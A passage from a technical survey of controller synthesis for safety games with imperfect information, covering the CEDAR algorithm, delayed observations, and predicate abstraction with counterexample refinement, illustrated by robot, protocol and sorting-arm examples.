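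A weakest strategy is useful as a safety monitor for software or users that might do something unsafe, and shields for learning agents use it this way. It can also be the input to a second program, which looks for the safe behaviour that uses the fewest resources or the least time.

The algorithm, CEDAR (Counter Example Driven Antichain Refinement), represents a strategy as a collection of pairs (i, A), where i is a knowledge set (Kuijper and van de Pol call it an information set) and A is a set of allowed actions. At a knowledge set K, the strategy allows every action in A for each pair whose i contains K. A smaller K can fit inside more of the stored sets, so a controller that knows more can have more allowed actions.

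The example is a game with two coins. In every round, the controller and the environment each choose a side, and the controller loses if both show heads. The environment may not choose heads twice in a row, and the controller cannot see the environment's coin. The state ht means "controller heads, environment tails", and the other states are named the same way. Play starts in ht, and CEDAR proceeds as follows.

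1. It starts with the most permissive strategy that avoids states with no way to continue. This is the single pair ({ht, th, tt}, {heads, tails}).
2. It looks for a counterexample: an information set and a possible next observation after which the strategy allows nothing. If the controller shows heads, the next state may be hh or ht. No stored set contains hh, so this observation is a counterexample.
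3. It repairs the strategy in two ways and keeps both results. One repair forbids heads, which gives ({ht, th, tt}, {tails}). The other demands more knowledge and removes the states from which hh could follow. Only th remains, because there the environment has just shown heads and cannot repeat it. This gives ({th}, {heads, tails}).
4. It looks for another counterexample, finds none, and stops. In the initial state ht the strategy allows tails, so the controller wins.

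The controller can never learn that the state is th, because it does not see the other coin. The second pair is correct but useless from this start. CEDAR, like the earlier antichain algorithms, does not take into account which knowledge sets can occur in play.

Each repair makes the strategy strictly less permissive but never forbids anything that the weakest safe strategy allows. There are finitely many strategies of this form, so the algorithm terminates with the weakest safe one.

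The repair step takes less computation than CPre because it handles one observation at a time. CPre has to find sets that work for every observation at once, which leads to the kᵐ combinations. For one counterexample, CEDAR takes each of the k largest stored information sets i″ in turn and removes from i only the states that could lead outside i″ under that counterexample's observation. This gives at most k candidates for each pair it repairs. To find counterexamples without going through the observations one by one, CEDAR computes the possible next states outside each i″ and keeps the observations that occur for every i″. The worst case is still exponential, since the number of repairs and stored pairs can grow exponentially.

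Like the abstraction methods, CEDAR uses counterexamples for refinement, but it refines a strategy rather than an abstract game. It works on the concrete states throughout, without grouping them. It starts with an overly permissive strategy and restricts it, whereas abstraction refinement starts with a coarse game that gives the controller too little power and adds detail. Every CEDAR counterexample is a real gap in the current strategy, so the algorithm does not need to check whether it is spurious.

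Kuijper and van de Pol compared a prototype with an algorithm that explores the knowledge game forwards from the start and stops early where it can. They generated two kinds of random games. The first had a single graph of 32 states, and the second combined four components of 4 states each, only one of which the controller could observe and influence directly. They counted how often each algorithm computed the successors or predecessors of a set.

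| Nine games of each kind | CEDAR, total operations | Forward exploration, total operations | Games in which CEDAR needed fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single graph | 1,433 | 1,689 | 4 of 9 |
| Four components | 224 | 914 | 7 of 9 |

CEDAR needed fewer operations than forward exploration in the four single-graph games that the controller could win. Forward exploration needed fewer in the five lost games, and it settled three of them after examining at most seven knowledge sets. Because it searches from the start of the game, it easily finds a loss that is close to the start, while CEDAR has to compute the whole strategy first.

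The results favour CEDAR on games made of several components, but they are preliminary. Kuijper and van de Pol chose dense graphs with many safe knowledge sets, and on sparser single graphs CEDAR needed about 3,300 operations on average. The operation counts also leave out the work of maintaining the pairs. Kuijper and van de Pol did not compare CEDAR with the earlier antichain algorithms, and they considered a fair comparison difficult because those algorithms compute winning sets, not weakest strategies.

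### When observations arrive late

Sometimes a controller sees the whole state, but only after a delay, as when a car receives the positions of other cars over a busy radio channel. Chen, Fränzle and colleagues, in *What's to Come is Still Unsure?*, treat this as a special case of imperfect information. With a delay of δ steps (a move by either player counts as one step), the controller must choose each action knowing only the states up to δ steps earlier, so it chooses its first actions before seeing any result.

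The controller knows its own actions, so its knowledge set depends only on the last state it has seen and the actions it has chosen since. A solver can use pairs of a state and a queue of pending actions in place of arbitrary sets of states. With |S| states, |A| actions and d pending actions, there are at most |S| × |A|ᵈ pairs. This bound grows exponentially with the delay d but only linearly with the number of states. With two possible actions and a queue of ten, it is 1,024 times the number of states.

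Chen and colleagues avoid building this whole game by solving the game for a delay of 0, then 1, and so on up to δ. A controller that wins with a long delay also wins with a shorter one, because it can hold back its actions. Any position lost at one delay is also lost at every longer delay, so the algorithm deletes it before going on. At each stage it keeps the most permissive winning strategy, since any action this strategy allows might be needed at the next delay.

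*Synthesizing Controllers for Safety Games under Delayed Information* (Chen, 2021) shows the algorithm's output on several games. In a small one with two actions, a and b, the controller wins with a delay of 2 but not 3. From the critical position, the environment can move to three others. In all three the controller can safely play b next, but the action after that must be b in two and a in the third. With a delay of 2, the controller sees where the environment went before choosing that later action, but with a delay of 3 it has to choose without knowing, and neither action is safe in all three positions. Once the algorithm deletes the critical position, the loss spreads back to the start.

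Chen's larger examples are games on grids from 4 × 4 to 7 × 8. The controller wins all of them with a delay of 2 and none with a delay of 3. The time reported for a delay of 3 rises from 0.25 seconds on the smallest grid to 109 seconds on the largest. In Chen and colleagues' benchmarks, even a simple implementation beat leading general-purpose synthesis tools once the delay was more than trivial. According to *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023), their work left open the exact complexity of both the algorithm and the problem.

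The algorithm assumes that every message takes exactly δ steps, but it also covers networks that deliver messages out of order within at most δ steps, because the controller can hold an early message until it is due. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) extends the model to timed games.

### Infinite games with a known finite division

The antichain method can also solve some games with infinitely many states. De Wulf and colleagues require a division of the states into finitely many blocks that meets these conditions:

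- Each action is legal in all the states of a block or in none of them.
- Each observation consists of whole blocks.
- The states that can follow a block under an action also form whole blocks.
- If one state in a block can reach another block under an action, every state in the first block can.

Suppose all the stored sets consist of whole blocks, as S does at the start. If an action works for a set that contains part of a block, it also works when the rest of that block is added. The largest sets for which an action works therefore also consist of whole blocks. Finitely many blocks give only finitely many antichains, so the algorithm must stop.

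The main application is to rectangular automata. These model machines with several modes and real-valued variables, such as temperatures, whose values and rates of change must stay within constant bounds. In the discrete-time version, the controller acts once per time unit and the environment decides how the variables change in between. Henzinger and Kopke had found a suitable division of the states for automata in which every variable is bounded or never decreases. Two states belong to the same block if they have the same mode and each variable has the same integer value in both or lies between the same two consecutive integers in both. All values above the largest constant in the description count as equal. De Wulf and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can decide these games with imperfect information in doubly exponential time if the observations use bounds of the same kind.

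They tested this on a cooling system, using HyTech, a verification tool for such automata. The temperature starts at 300, and the environment secretly chooses slow cooling, by 9 to 10 degrees per time unit, or fast cooling, by 25 to 30. The controller must stop the system with action a when the temperature is below 280 in slow mode, and with action b when it is below 270 in fast mode. Its sensor can read H at 280 or above and L at 285 or below, so either reading is possible between 280 and 285.

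After one time unit, the temperature is between 290 and 291 in slow mode, so the reading is H, and between 270 and 275 in fast mode, so the reading is L. The second reading reveals the mode, which the controller has to remember because later readings can be the same in both modes. HyTech computed an antichain of eight sets, seven of which appear in the resulting strategy.

The method needs the division before it starts. Earlier theory supplied one for rectangular automata, but not for arbitrary infinite games described by formulas.

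## Building a small abstract game from predicates

*Abstraction Refinement for Games with Incomplete Information* (Dimitrova and Finkbeiner, 2008) turns an infinite game with imperfect information into a finite game with full observation, which the ordinary backward computation can solve. The construction needs only the formulas that describe the game and a finite list of predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions on the variables, such as x < 6.

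Dimitrova's poster *Automatic Abstraction for Complex Partial Designs* illustrates the idea with the bakery protocol, in which two processes, A and B, take turns entering their critical sections. Each process draws a numbered ticket, and the process with the lower number goes first. The numbers can grow without limit, so the game has infinitely many states. The controller is process B, whose waiting condition is still missing. B can read A's ticket but not A's current program line.

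With the two predicates "A's ticket is 0" and "A is in its critical section", a valuation assigns true or false to each and stands for the set of all concrete states that fit. Two predicates give four valuations, however many ticket numbers there are. B can tell whether A's ticket is 0 but not whether A is in its critical section. If the ticket is not 0, B must therefore allow for two valuations, one with A inside the critical section and one with A outside. The abstract state is the set containing both.

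Grouping states also loses facts about the protocol. In the actual protocol, A never enters its critical section with ticket 0, because it always draws a higher number first. But the group "ticket 0, A outside" includes a state in which both tickets are 0 and A is already waiting to enter. Play never reaches this state, but because A could enter from it, the abstract game lets A enter with ticket 0.

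### Abstract states and moves

A predicate is observable if it mentions only variables that the controller can see. An abstract state is a non-empty set of valuations that agree on every observable predicate, including the predicate that records whose turn it is. Each valuation in the set must match at least one concrete state. An abstract state is like a knowledge set, but made of groups of concrete states instead of single ones.

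To define the moves, let A be an abstract state and let o be a choice of truth values for the observable predicates. Let Next(A, o) be the set of valuations a′ that meet two conditions:

- a′ gives the observable predicates the values in o.
- Some concrete state in A has a move to some concrete state in a′.

An automatic solver for logical formulas can check the second condition. For example, to find out whether a robot with −4 < y < 4 can reach y ≥ 4 by going north, the solver checks whether −4 < y < 4, y′ = y + 1 and y′ ≥ 4 can all be true at once. They can, since y = 3 gives y′ = 4.

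As in abstraction under full observation, the environment gets may transitions and the controller gets must transitions:

- The environment can move from A to Next(A, o) whenever that set is not empty.
- The controller can move from A to Next(A, o) only if every concrete state in A has a move into that set.

As in the knowledge game, an abstract state is an error if at least one of its valuations fits an error state.

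### One round of the robot game

For the robot that sees only x, Dimitrova starts with the predicates in the error condition and adds others for the robot's moves and for whose turn it is.

| Observable predicates | Hidden predicates |
|---|---|
| It is the environment's turn | y ≥ 4 |
| The chosen move is north; is east; is south | y ≤ −4 |
| x < 6 | More than three moves made (k > 3) |
| x ≥ 9 | The robot has hit the inner wall or gone back through it |
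| x ≤ −1 | |

West needs no predicate of its own, because it is the move that remains when the other three are false.

The abstract game starts in a set with a single valuation: −1 < x < 6, −4 < y < 4, at most three moves made, and no trouble at the inner wall. Both real starting states, (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), fit this valuation, as do many other states, such as (4, 3, 3).

Suppose the robot chooses north. Every state in the group allows this, so the must transition exists. The environment then carries out the move, adding 1 to both y and k. Four valuations are now possible, since y reaches 4 only if it was 3, and k passes 3 only if it was 3. Because x has not changed, the four valuations agree on all observable predicates and form one abstract state. In three of them the robot has hit the north wall, run out of time, or both, so the whole set is an error, although the real robot would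 be safely at y = 1 or y = 2.

The other moves also lose at once. South may lead to y ≤ −4, east may leave the robot out of time with x below 6, and west may lead to x ≤ −1. Only the error after west can actually occur from the start, because moving west from x = 0 leads to x = −2. The controller loses this abstract game in one round mostly because the predicates are too coarse.

With even fewer predicates, the controller could not choose its direction. Dimitrova shows this in a version of the game where the robot sees everything. Without predicates for the moves, the starting state has just one abstract successor, which stands for all four directions, so the controller can win only if every direction is safe.

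Coarse groups can also make the controller lose information. Suppose the only predicate about y is y = 1, and the robot has learned from a sensor that y = 1. If it goes north and then south, it is back at y = 1. But after the move north, the abstract game records only y ≠ 1, which includes both y = 2 and y = 0. After the move south, the abstract state therefore includes valuations with y = 1 and with y ≠ 1. Adding the predicate y = 2 preserves the robot's knowledge, because moving south from y = 2 always leads to y = 1.

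### Predicates first, subsets second

Dimitrova and Finkbeiner group the states first and then form sets of groups. For a finite game, one could instead build the knowledge game first and then abstract it with the methods for full observation. They reject this order because the number of knowledge sets may explode before the abstraction can reduce it.

The 30-state game with an added error state has a full knowledge game of more than half a billion states, but its abstract game can be built from one hidden predicate, "the state is an error", and observable predicates for the turn and the chosen action. Play starts in a set whose only valuation makes the error predicate false. Actions a and b are legal in all 30 ordinary states and never lead to the error state, so the controller can win by repeating a forever, and the abstract game never has to distinguish the 30 states from one another.

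A weaker procedure that sounds equivalent to this construction first builds a small game with imperfect information whose states are single valuations, then applies the ordinary subset construction to that game. Dimitrova points out that the results differ, because whether the controller has a move to one valuation can depend on its moves to others that look the same.

For example, in a guessing game, the controller sets a visible guess g to 0 or 1, while a hidden number h is 0, 1 or 2. The predicates are g = 0 and g = h. Suppose it is the controller's turn and the current valuation is g = 0 and g ≠ h, so h must be 1 or 2. If the controller changes its guess to 1, then g = h becomes true when h = 1 and stays false when h = 2. Neither resulting valuation can be reached from every state with the current valuation, so there is no must transition to either. A game built from single valuations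 would therefore forbid the controller to guess 1.

Dimitrova and Finkbeiner's construction requires only that every state in the group have a move into the set containing both valuations. Every state has one, so the controller keeps the move. This is safe because the controller cannot tell the two outcomes apart. Such a move is an ordinary must transition between abstract states, but between valuations it resembles the must transitions to sets of groups that de Alfaro and colleagues use for games with full observation.

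### Hidden predicates cost more

With two observable and three hidden predicates, there are 2² = 4 possible observations. For each of them, the hidden predicates have 2³ = 8 valuations, and any non-empty set of these can be an abstract state. This gives at most 4 × (2⁸ − 1) = 1,020 abstract states. With m observable and h hidden predicates, the maximum is

2^m × (2^(2^h) − 1).

| Observable predicates | Hidden predicates | Most abstract states possible |
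|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1,020 |
| 3 | 3 | 2,040 |
| 2 | 4 | 262,140 |
| 2 | 5 | 17,179,869,180 |

Each new observable predicate doubles the maximum, while a new hidden predicate roughly squares the number of sets for each observation, because it doubles the number of valuations the sets can contain.

Contradictions between predicates reduce these numbers. The robot's seven observable and four hidden predicates would allow 8,388,480 abstract states if all combinations were possible. But y cannot be both at least 4 and at most −4, which leaves 12 of the 16 hidden valuations. Two turns, four moves and four ranges of x give the seven observable predicates only 32 consistent combinations. The maximum therefore falls to 32 × (2¹² − 1) = 131,040.

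Play usually reaches only a small part of what remains. Fu, Dimitrova and Topcu (2014), in *Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis*, applied the construction to a robot that must avoid two moving obstacles and learns its exact y position only at every other step. Their final abstract game had only 2,516 states, although its 45 predicates allow about 35 trillion valuations even before any sets are formed. This is one example, and the size of the game is still doubly exponential in the number of hidden predicates in the worst case.

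### How the abstract controller can know too little

The abstract controller sees only the values of the observable predicates, so it may know less than the real controller even when the hidden predicates are well chosen.

One cause is a predicate that mixes visible and hidden variables. The controller cannot always work out the value of such a predicate, so the construction has to treat it as hidden. In some states, however, the visible variable alone determines its value. Suppose that in every round the environment picks a visible number x, either 0 or 5, and a hidden number y, either 1 or 2. The controller must answer whether x > y. The real controller wins because 5 is larger than both possible values of y and 0 is smaller than both.

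If x > y is the only predicate about these numbers, the abstract controller has no information. Its abstract state always contains one valuation with x > y and one with x ≤ y, and either answer is wrong for one of them. Adding the observable predicate x > 2 leaves each abstract state with only one correct answer. When x > 2 is true, x must be 5, so no concrete state fits x ≤ y. When it is false, x must be 0, so none fits x > y. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner conclude that refinement should look for predicates that don't mix visible and hidden variables.

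Keeping the variables apart is not enough, because the controller may need observations from several steps to infer a hidden value. In an example from the paper, the controller must output the value of a hidden bit h, and at each step it sees a nonzero number r. If h = 0, r keeps the same sign, and if h = 1, r changes sign at every step. A single reading reveals nothing about h, but the controller can determine h by comparing the signs of two consecutive readings.

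The table shows what the abstract controller knows about h if the first reading is positive.

| Predicates | After the first reading | After the second reading |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | h may be 0 or 1 | h may be 0 or 1 |
| h = 0 and r > 0 | h may be 0 or 1 | h = 0 if r is positive, h = 1 if r is negative |

With the predicate r > 0, the valuation "r positive, h = 0" leads only to itself, while "r positive, h = 1" leads only to "r negative, h = 1". The two results differ on an observable predicate, so they belong to different abstract states. Without r > 0, they would belong to the same abstract state, and the controller would never learn the value of h.

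A search for winning values of r would miss this predicate, because the controller has to match h, not r, and can win whatever the value of r is. The sign of r matters only for what it reveals when combined with the previous sign. An algorithm can find such predicates by comparing whole histories in a counterexample.

The variables a player can observe can also change during play. In Fu and colleagues' model, a robot may see an obstacle only if the obstacle is within two units in each direction. They include the predicates for this visibility condition in the initial abstraction, so all concrete states in a group have the same visible variables. The construction can then decide which predicates are observable in each group.

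### From an abstract win to a real controller

Dimitrova and Finkbeiner's soundness theorem states that if the controller has a winning strategy in the abstract game, it has a winning observation-based strategy in the concrete game.

The proof compares the abstract game with the knowledge game, using a relation called alternating simulation. Ordinary simulation requires one system to match every step of another. *Alternating refinement relations* generalizes this idea to systems whose steps are moves in a game. Here the knowledge game must match every move of the abstract controller, and the abstract game must match every move of the environment in the knowledge game.

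An abstract state A covers a knowledge set K if every state in K fits some valuation in A. The proof shows that the current abstract state always covers the current knowledge set.

1. **Start.** The states in an initial knowledge set look the same, so they agree on all observable predicates. They therefore all fit valuations in a single initial abstract state.
2. **The controller's turn.** Suppose the abstract strategy moves from A to A′. The must condition guarantees that any state in K has an action leading into A′. The states in K offer the same actions, and the same action leads from all of them to states that look the same. These results agree on the observable predicates, so they all lie in A′. One action therefore takes the whole of K into A′.
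3. **The environment's turn.** After the environment's move and the next observation, the controller has a new knowledge set K′. Its states agree on the observable predicates, so they all fit valuations in one set Next(A, o). This set is not empty, so the abstract environment has a may transition to it.
4. **Errors.** The abstract strategy never reaches an abstract state that contains an erroneous valuation. Since that abstract state covers the current knowledge set, the knowledge set contains no error state either.

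The abstract strategy therefore gives a winning strategy in the knowledge game, which gives an observation-based strategy in the original game. The proof does not require the original game to be finite.

The resulting controller needs only finite memory. Dimitrova builds it as a machine with one memory state for each abstract state, plus one for the start and one for observations that cannot occur under the strategy. After each observation, the machine evaluates the observable predicates, goes to the corresponding abstract state and looks up its next move. An abstract move can stand for several concrete actions. If the move is "make the output equal to the input", the machine stores a rule such as "output 1 if the input is 1, and output 2 if it is 2". The machine needs only finitely many such rules, even though the visible variables may take infinitely many values.

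The method therefore cannot solve a game that requires unlimited memory. Suppose a lamp flashes some number of times and the controller must then press a button the same number of times. The controller can win by counting, but there is no limit to how high it may have to count. No finite machine can do this, so by the theorem no finite set of predicates gives an abstract game that the controller wins.

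### When a new predicate removes moves

Adding a predicate can hurt the controller, even though one would expect it to make the abstract game more accurate. Dimitrova gives an example in which one extra predicate removes all of the controller's moves. The game has an input variable, in, and an output variable, out, both visible to the controller. It is the controller's turn, out is 0 and in is positive. The controller can set out to 1 or 2.

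| Predicates, besides the turn | One group of states in which the controller moves | The controller's abstract moves |
|---|---|---|
| out = 0, out = 1, out = 2, in > 0 | out = 0, in > 0 | Set out to 1, or set out to 2 |
| The same, plus in = out | out = 0, in > 0, in ≠ out | None |
| The same, plus in = 1 and in = 2 | out = 0, in = 1, in ≠ out | Set out to 1, or set out to 2 |

Before the predicate in = out is added, setting out to 1 takes every state in the group to the same new group, so the must transition exists. The predicate splits that new group into states where in is 1, and so equals out, and states where the two differ. Neither half is reachable from every state in the original group, so neither has a must transition. The same happens when the controller sets out to 2. In the guessing game, the two halves could stay together in one abstract state because g = h was hidden. Here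 the controller sees both variables, so in = out is observable and the halves must be separate.

The real controller still has both moves in every state, so the loss comes entirely from the abstraction. The predicates in = 1 and in = 2 restore the moves by splitting the group the controller starts from. In the group with in = 1, setting out to 1 always makes the two variables equal, and setting it to 2 always makes them differ.

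The problem also arises without imperfect information. Shoham and Grumberg (2004), in *Monotonic Abstraction-Refinement for CTL*, describe it for verification, where the task is to check a finished system. Splitting a group can destroy the must transitions that lead into it, so a property that was provable on the coarser model may not be provable on the refined one. They call refinement monotonic if this cannot happen.

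Dimitrova and Finkbeiner make the controller's moves monotonic by adding predicates only to the states where the controller moves. For each combination of observable predicates, the algorithm computes when the controller can reach it. The controller changes only its own output and whose turn it is, so the algorithm can substitute each possible output into the predicates. Substituting 1 and 2 for out in the predicate in = out gives in = 1 and in = 2, the two predicates that restored the moves.

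After this split, either all the states in a controller group can reach a given combination of observable predicates or none of them can. The controller therefore keeps its moves, and the abstraction adds no dead ends. The extra predicates are always observable, so each one at most doubles the number of controller states.

The algorithm does not have to repeat the repair, because the controller's must transitions always lead to environment states, which the extra predicates do not split. The transitions into the newly split controller states are the environment's may transitions. Splitting their target cannot remove them, because any concrete move into the old group still leads into one of its parts.

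Researchers have proposed other repairs for verification. One keeps the old groups alongside the new ones, so that no must transition disappears. Shoham and Grumberg object that the old transitions still lead to the old, coarse groups, so an algorithm cannot combine them with what the refinement added. They instead let a must transition lead to a set of groups. The number of such transitions can be exponential in the number of groups, although Shoham and Grumberg's construction avoids this in many cases. Dimitrova's repair avoids transitions to sets of groups but relies on the controller changing only its own visible variables.

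*Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement* (Onderka and Ratschan, 2024) avoids the problem by splitting inputs instead of states. Its example is a controller for aircraft landing gear with a three-bit state, whose first bit shows whether the gear is retracted. With all states in one group, an algorithm can prove that the system has a next step. After a split by the first bit, it no longer can, because some states with first bit 0 can only keep that bit and others can only change it. The paper's method instead works forwards from the start, leaves input bits unknown, and fixes their values only where the proof requires it. All transitions in the resulting model are definite, so it has no separate must transitions that a split could remove. In the example, splitting one well-chosen input was enough to find a bug that left the gear permanently retracted, while splitting states took several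 refinements. However, the method checks finished systems and does not construct strategies for a controller.

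## Telling a spurious counterexample from a real lack of information

When the controller loses the abstract game, the environment's winning strategy is a finite tree in which every path ends in an abstract error state. Some of these errors may exist only because the abstraction groups states too coarsely, or because the abstract controller cannot observe something that the real controller can.

Dimitrova and Finkbeiner check the tree by translating it into a single logical formula. The formula is satisfiable, meaning some values of its variables make it true, exactly when the concrete game contains a counterexample that follows the tree. If the formula is unsatisfiable, its parts show whether the abstract moves or the abstract observations were too coarse.

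### A formula for each sequence of actions

The algorithm first lists the traces of the tree. A trace is the sequence of actions the controller plays from the root to a leaf. If one abstract move stands for several concrete actions, each gives a separate trace.

For each trace, the algorithm writes a trace formula, which means that playing exactly these actions in the concrete game can end in an error. The formula contains a copy of the game's variables for each moment of play, and it joins four conditions:

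1. The first state is an initial state.
2. Every state fits the abstract state at the corresponding node of the tree.
3. Each state follows from the one before it under the rules of the game, with the controller playing the actions of the trace.
4. The last state is an error state, or the next action of the trace is illegal there.

If the same actions fit several paths through the tree, it is enough for one of the paths to meet these conditions.

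In the coarse abstract game from the previous section, every first move led to an abstract error, so the traces are the single moves north, south, east and west. Only the error after west can really occur from the start, so the trace formula for west is satisfiable and the other three are not. Dimitrova uses a tree one move deeper, with sixteen traces, where the formula for going north twice is unsatisfiable.

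Now suppose that new predicates have made the abstract moves exact. For the robot without the sensor, the abstract tree then has the same 142 leaves as the tree of knowledge sets described earlier. One of its traces is the plan of going straight east. Leaving out the move counter and the conditions about abstract states, the formula for this trace is the conjunction of these lines:

- x₀ = 0, and y₀ = 0 or y₀ = 1
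- x₁ = x₀ + 2 and y₁ = y₀
- x₂ = x₁ + 2 and y₂ = y₁
- x₃ = x₂ + 2 and y₃ = y₂
- y₃ ≤ 0 or y₃ ≥ 2

The third move crosses the wall, and the last line requires the robot to miss the door. The only solution has y₀ = 0.

Another trace is the plan to go north once and then east three times. Its formula begins with the same line, continues with x₁ = x₀ and y₁ = y₀ + 1, and then describes the three moves east. The robot must again miss the door, which now requires y₀ = 1.

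Each plan can therefore fail, but the robot loses the game only if it has to choose a plan before it can tell the two starts apart. Neither formula on its own shows whether this is the case.

### Which variables two sequences share

The tree formula joins all the trace formulas with "and". Its meaning depends on which variables the trace formulas have in common. If they had none in common, the tree formula would be satisfiable whenever each trace formula is, and the check would ignore everything the controller sees. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner therefore use two rules:

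- **Observable variables:** two traces share the value at a node as long as the controller has played the same actions on the way there. Once the actions differ, the traces have separate copies.
- **Hidden variables:** each trace has its own copy from the start.

An index on each variable implements the rules. Let n be a node, τ a trace that passes through it, and p the part of τ that the controller has already played at n. An observable variable v becomes v[n, p], and a hidden variable v becomes v[n, τ]. Two traces that begin with the same actions therefore share observable variables at their common nodes until the actions differ, but each trace has its own hidden variables.

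The next table applies this to three plans, with E for east and N for north. Instead of the node, it gives the number of moves made.

| Value | Plan EEE | Plan EENE | Plan NEEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| x at the start | x₀ | x₀ | x₀ |
| x after one move | x₁[E] | x₁[E] | x₁[N] |
| x after two moves | x₂[EE] | x₂[EE] | x₂[NE] |
| x after three moves | x₃[EEE] | x₃[EEN] | x₃[NEE] |
| y at the start | y₀[EEE] | y₀[EENE] | y₀[NEEE] |

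The plans EEE and EENE share every reading of x up to the point where the robot must choose between a third move east and a move north. An observation-based strategy can choose differently at that point only if the readings so far differ. A counterexample must therefore defeat both plans with the same readings up to that point.

The hidden values can differ because several states may produce the same readings, and each may defeat a different plan. Since y₀ is indexed by the whole trace, the starting value of y can even depend on moves the robot makes later. As in the knowledge game, this is legitimate because a deterministic strategy fixes the later moves in advance.

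Fu and colleagues use a simpler index, the node alone. This is enough because their abstract game has a predicate for each action, so only one sequence of actions leads to each node. Their robot sees only nearby obstacles, so an obstacle's position is a shared variable at nodes where the obstacle is in view and a separate one at nodes where it is not.

A counterexample has to work for every choice of the controller. When the controller has finitely many actions, the list of traces replaces this universal quantifier with a finite conjunction, so a solver only has to find values for the variables. In timed games the controller also chooses how long to wait, which gives it infinitely many actions, so Dimitrova needs a separate layer of refinement to handle those choices.

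However, the formula can be large. With four actions, a tree d moves deep can have 4ᵈ traces. The robot's tree has 142 traces after four moves.

### Why the formula is exact

An abstract counterexample is real if the concrete game has a knowledge-based counterexample tree that follows it. Each node of this tree has a set of indistinguishable states, which must fit the abstract state at the corresponding abstract node. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner prove that the tree formula is satisfiable if and only if the abstract counterexample is real.

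Suppose first that the formula is satisfiable. A solution contains one finite play for each trace, and each play ends in an error. For every sequence of actions that begins some trace, collect the states that the plays have reached after those actions. These plays share the values of all observable variables, so the collected states look the same to the controller. Each of them follows from a state collected one step earlier. The traces cover every legal action, and every path ends at an error. The collected sets therefore form a knowledge-based counterexample tree. (In her proof, Dimitrova uses larger sets, which contain every state that fits the actions and observations, but the smaller ones are enough.)

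Conversely, suppose the concrete game has a knowledge-based counterexample tree that follows the abstract one. The actions of any trace lead down this tree to a leaf that contains an error state. That state is a successor of some state at the parent node, and so on back to the root. This gives a play that satisfies the trace formula.

Two traces pass through the same nodes until their actions differ. All the states at a node look the same, so the two plays agree on the observable variables up to that point. They may disagree on the hidden variables, but each trace has its own copy of those. Therefore, the plays together satisfy the tree formula.

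If the tree formula is satisfiable, the controller loses the concrete game, because a knowledge-based counterexample tree defeats every observation-based strategy. An unsatisfiable formula doesn't prove that the controller wins. For example, the coarse tree with the four single moves is spurious for the robot without the sensor, but a different tree proves that this robot loses.

### The three verdicts

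The algorithm tests the trace formulas one at a time and then all together.

| Each trace formula alone | All of them together | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Spurious, because the abstract moves are too coarse |
| All are satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Spurious, because the abstract observations are too coarse |
| All are satisfiable | Satisfiable | Real loss |

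A single trace formula can reveal coarse moves because it concerns a fixed list of actions, which the controller can play without any information. If the list leads to an error in the abstract game but never along the same path in the concrete game, then the abstract game must contain moves that cannot all occur in sequence in the concrete game.

In the second case, every list of actions can fail, but no single set of readings is compatible with all the failures, so whatever the real controller observes, at least one list avoids the error that the tree assigns to it. The real controller could use its readings to pick that list, but the abstract controller lacks the predicates to do so.

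A tree can have both faults at once. If a trace formula is unsatisfiable, the algorithm refines the moves first and looks for missing observations later.

### The robot with and without its sensor

For the robot, each of the 142 trace formulas comes down to a condition on the starting value of y.

| Trace | Number of traces | Starting values that lead to the error |
|---|---|---|
| East three times | 1 | y = 0 |
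| One move north and three east, ending with east | 3 | y = 1 |
| North three times | 1 | y = 1 |
| All others | 137 | Either |

If the robot moves north three times from y = 1, it runs into the outer wall at y = 4. The other 137 traces include every plan that runs out of time and every plan that crosses the inner wall after a move south.

Without the sensor, the traces share only the values of x, the chosen moves and whose turn it is. The moves determine x, so two traces with the same moves so far always agree on x. The solver can set y₀[EEE] to 0 and y₀[NEEE] to 1, and it can choose a suitable value for every other trace in the same way. The tree formula is therefore satisfiable, so the loss is real.

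With the sensor yo, the initial condition also requires yo₀ = y₀. Suppose the abstract game has no predicate about yo yet. Its abstract controller then knows no more than before, and the environment can win with a tree that has the same 142 traces. Each trace formula is still satisfiable on its own. But yo is observable, and all traces share its first value because the robot has not yet moved. The plan EEE fails only if

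yo₀ = y₀[EEE] = 0,

and the plan NEEE fails only if

yo₀ = y₀[NEEE] = 1.

No value of yo₀ meets both conditions. The counterexample is spurious, and the verdict is that the abstract observations are too coarse.

The plan EEE conflicts in the same way with each of the four traces that need y = 1, and any one of these conflicts is enough to refute the tree. In Dimitrova's original game, where y can start anywhere between 0 and 1, the example conflict is between three moves east and three moves north. Going north three times cannot win, because it leaves the robot at x = 0 with one move left. But if the robot starts at y = 0, it has not yet made an error after those three moves, although the tree shows one. The conflict therefore refutes this tree without supplying a winning plan. It also provides the information needed to compute a new predicate about yo, as the next section explains.

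### When one reading is not enough

The robot's conflict involves a single reading at the start. In another example from Dimitrova, the controller has to combine readings from two moments. A robotic arm must sort items of type 0 and type 1 into separate boxes, but it cannot see the type. It first observes the item's size. One step later, when the size is no longer visible, it observes whether the weight is below 3, from 3 to just under 6, or at least 6.

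| | Weight if the size is 1 | Weight if the size is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | 1 to 2 | Above 2, up to 5 |
| Type 1 | 4 to 7 | Above 7, up to 10 |

The first abstract game has no predicates about size or weight, so the abstract controller has to guess. The game's counterexample tree has two traces, one for each box. Choosing box 0 fails if the item has type 1, and choosing box 1 fails if it has type 0. Both trace formulas are satisfiable.

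Both readings come before the choice of box, so the two traces share them. The tree formula can be satisfied only if an item of type 0 and an item of type 1 have the same size and the same rough weight. At size 1, type 0 items weigh less than 3 and type 1 items weigh at least 4. At size 2, type 0 items weigh less than 6 and type 1 items weigh more than 7. No such pair exists, so the counterexample is spurious.

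If the traces shared only one of the readings, the formula would be satisfiable, because items of both types come in both sizes, and a type 0 item of weight 5 gives the same rough weight as a type 1 item of weight 4. An arm with only one of its sensors would therefore really lose the game. The traces must share the observable variables at every moment before their actions differ, because if they shared only the latest reading, the check would wrongly classify the loss here as real.

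### Checking with exact knowledge sets

In finite games, an algorithm can also check a counterexample without formulas. Bharadwaj, Dimitrova and Topcu (2017), in *Synthesis of Surveillance Strategies via Belief Abstraction*, study a robot that must track a moving target. The robot loses if the unseen target could be in more than a set number of places. To keep the game small, the abstraction groups the target's possible locations into blocks.

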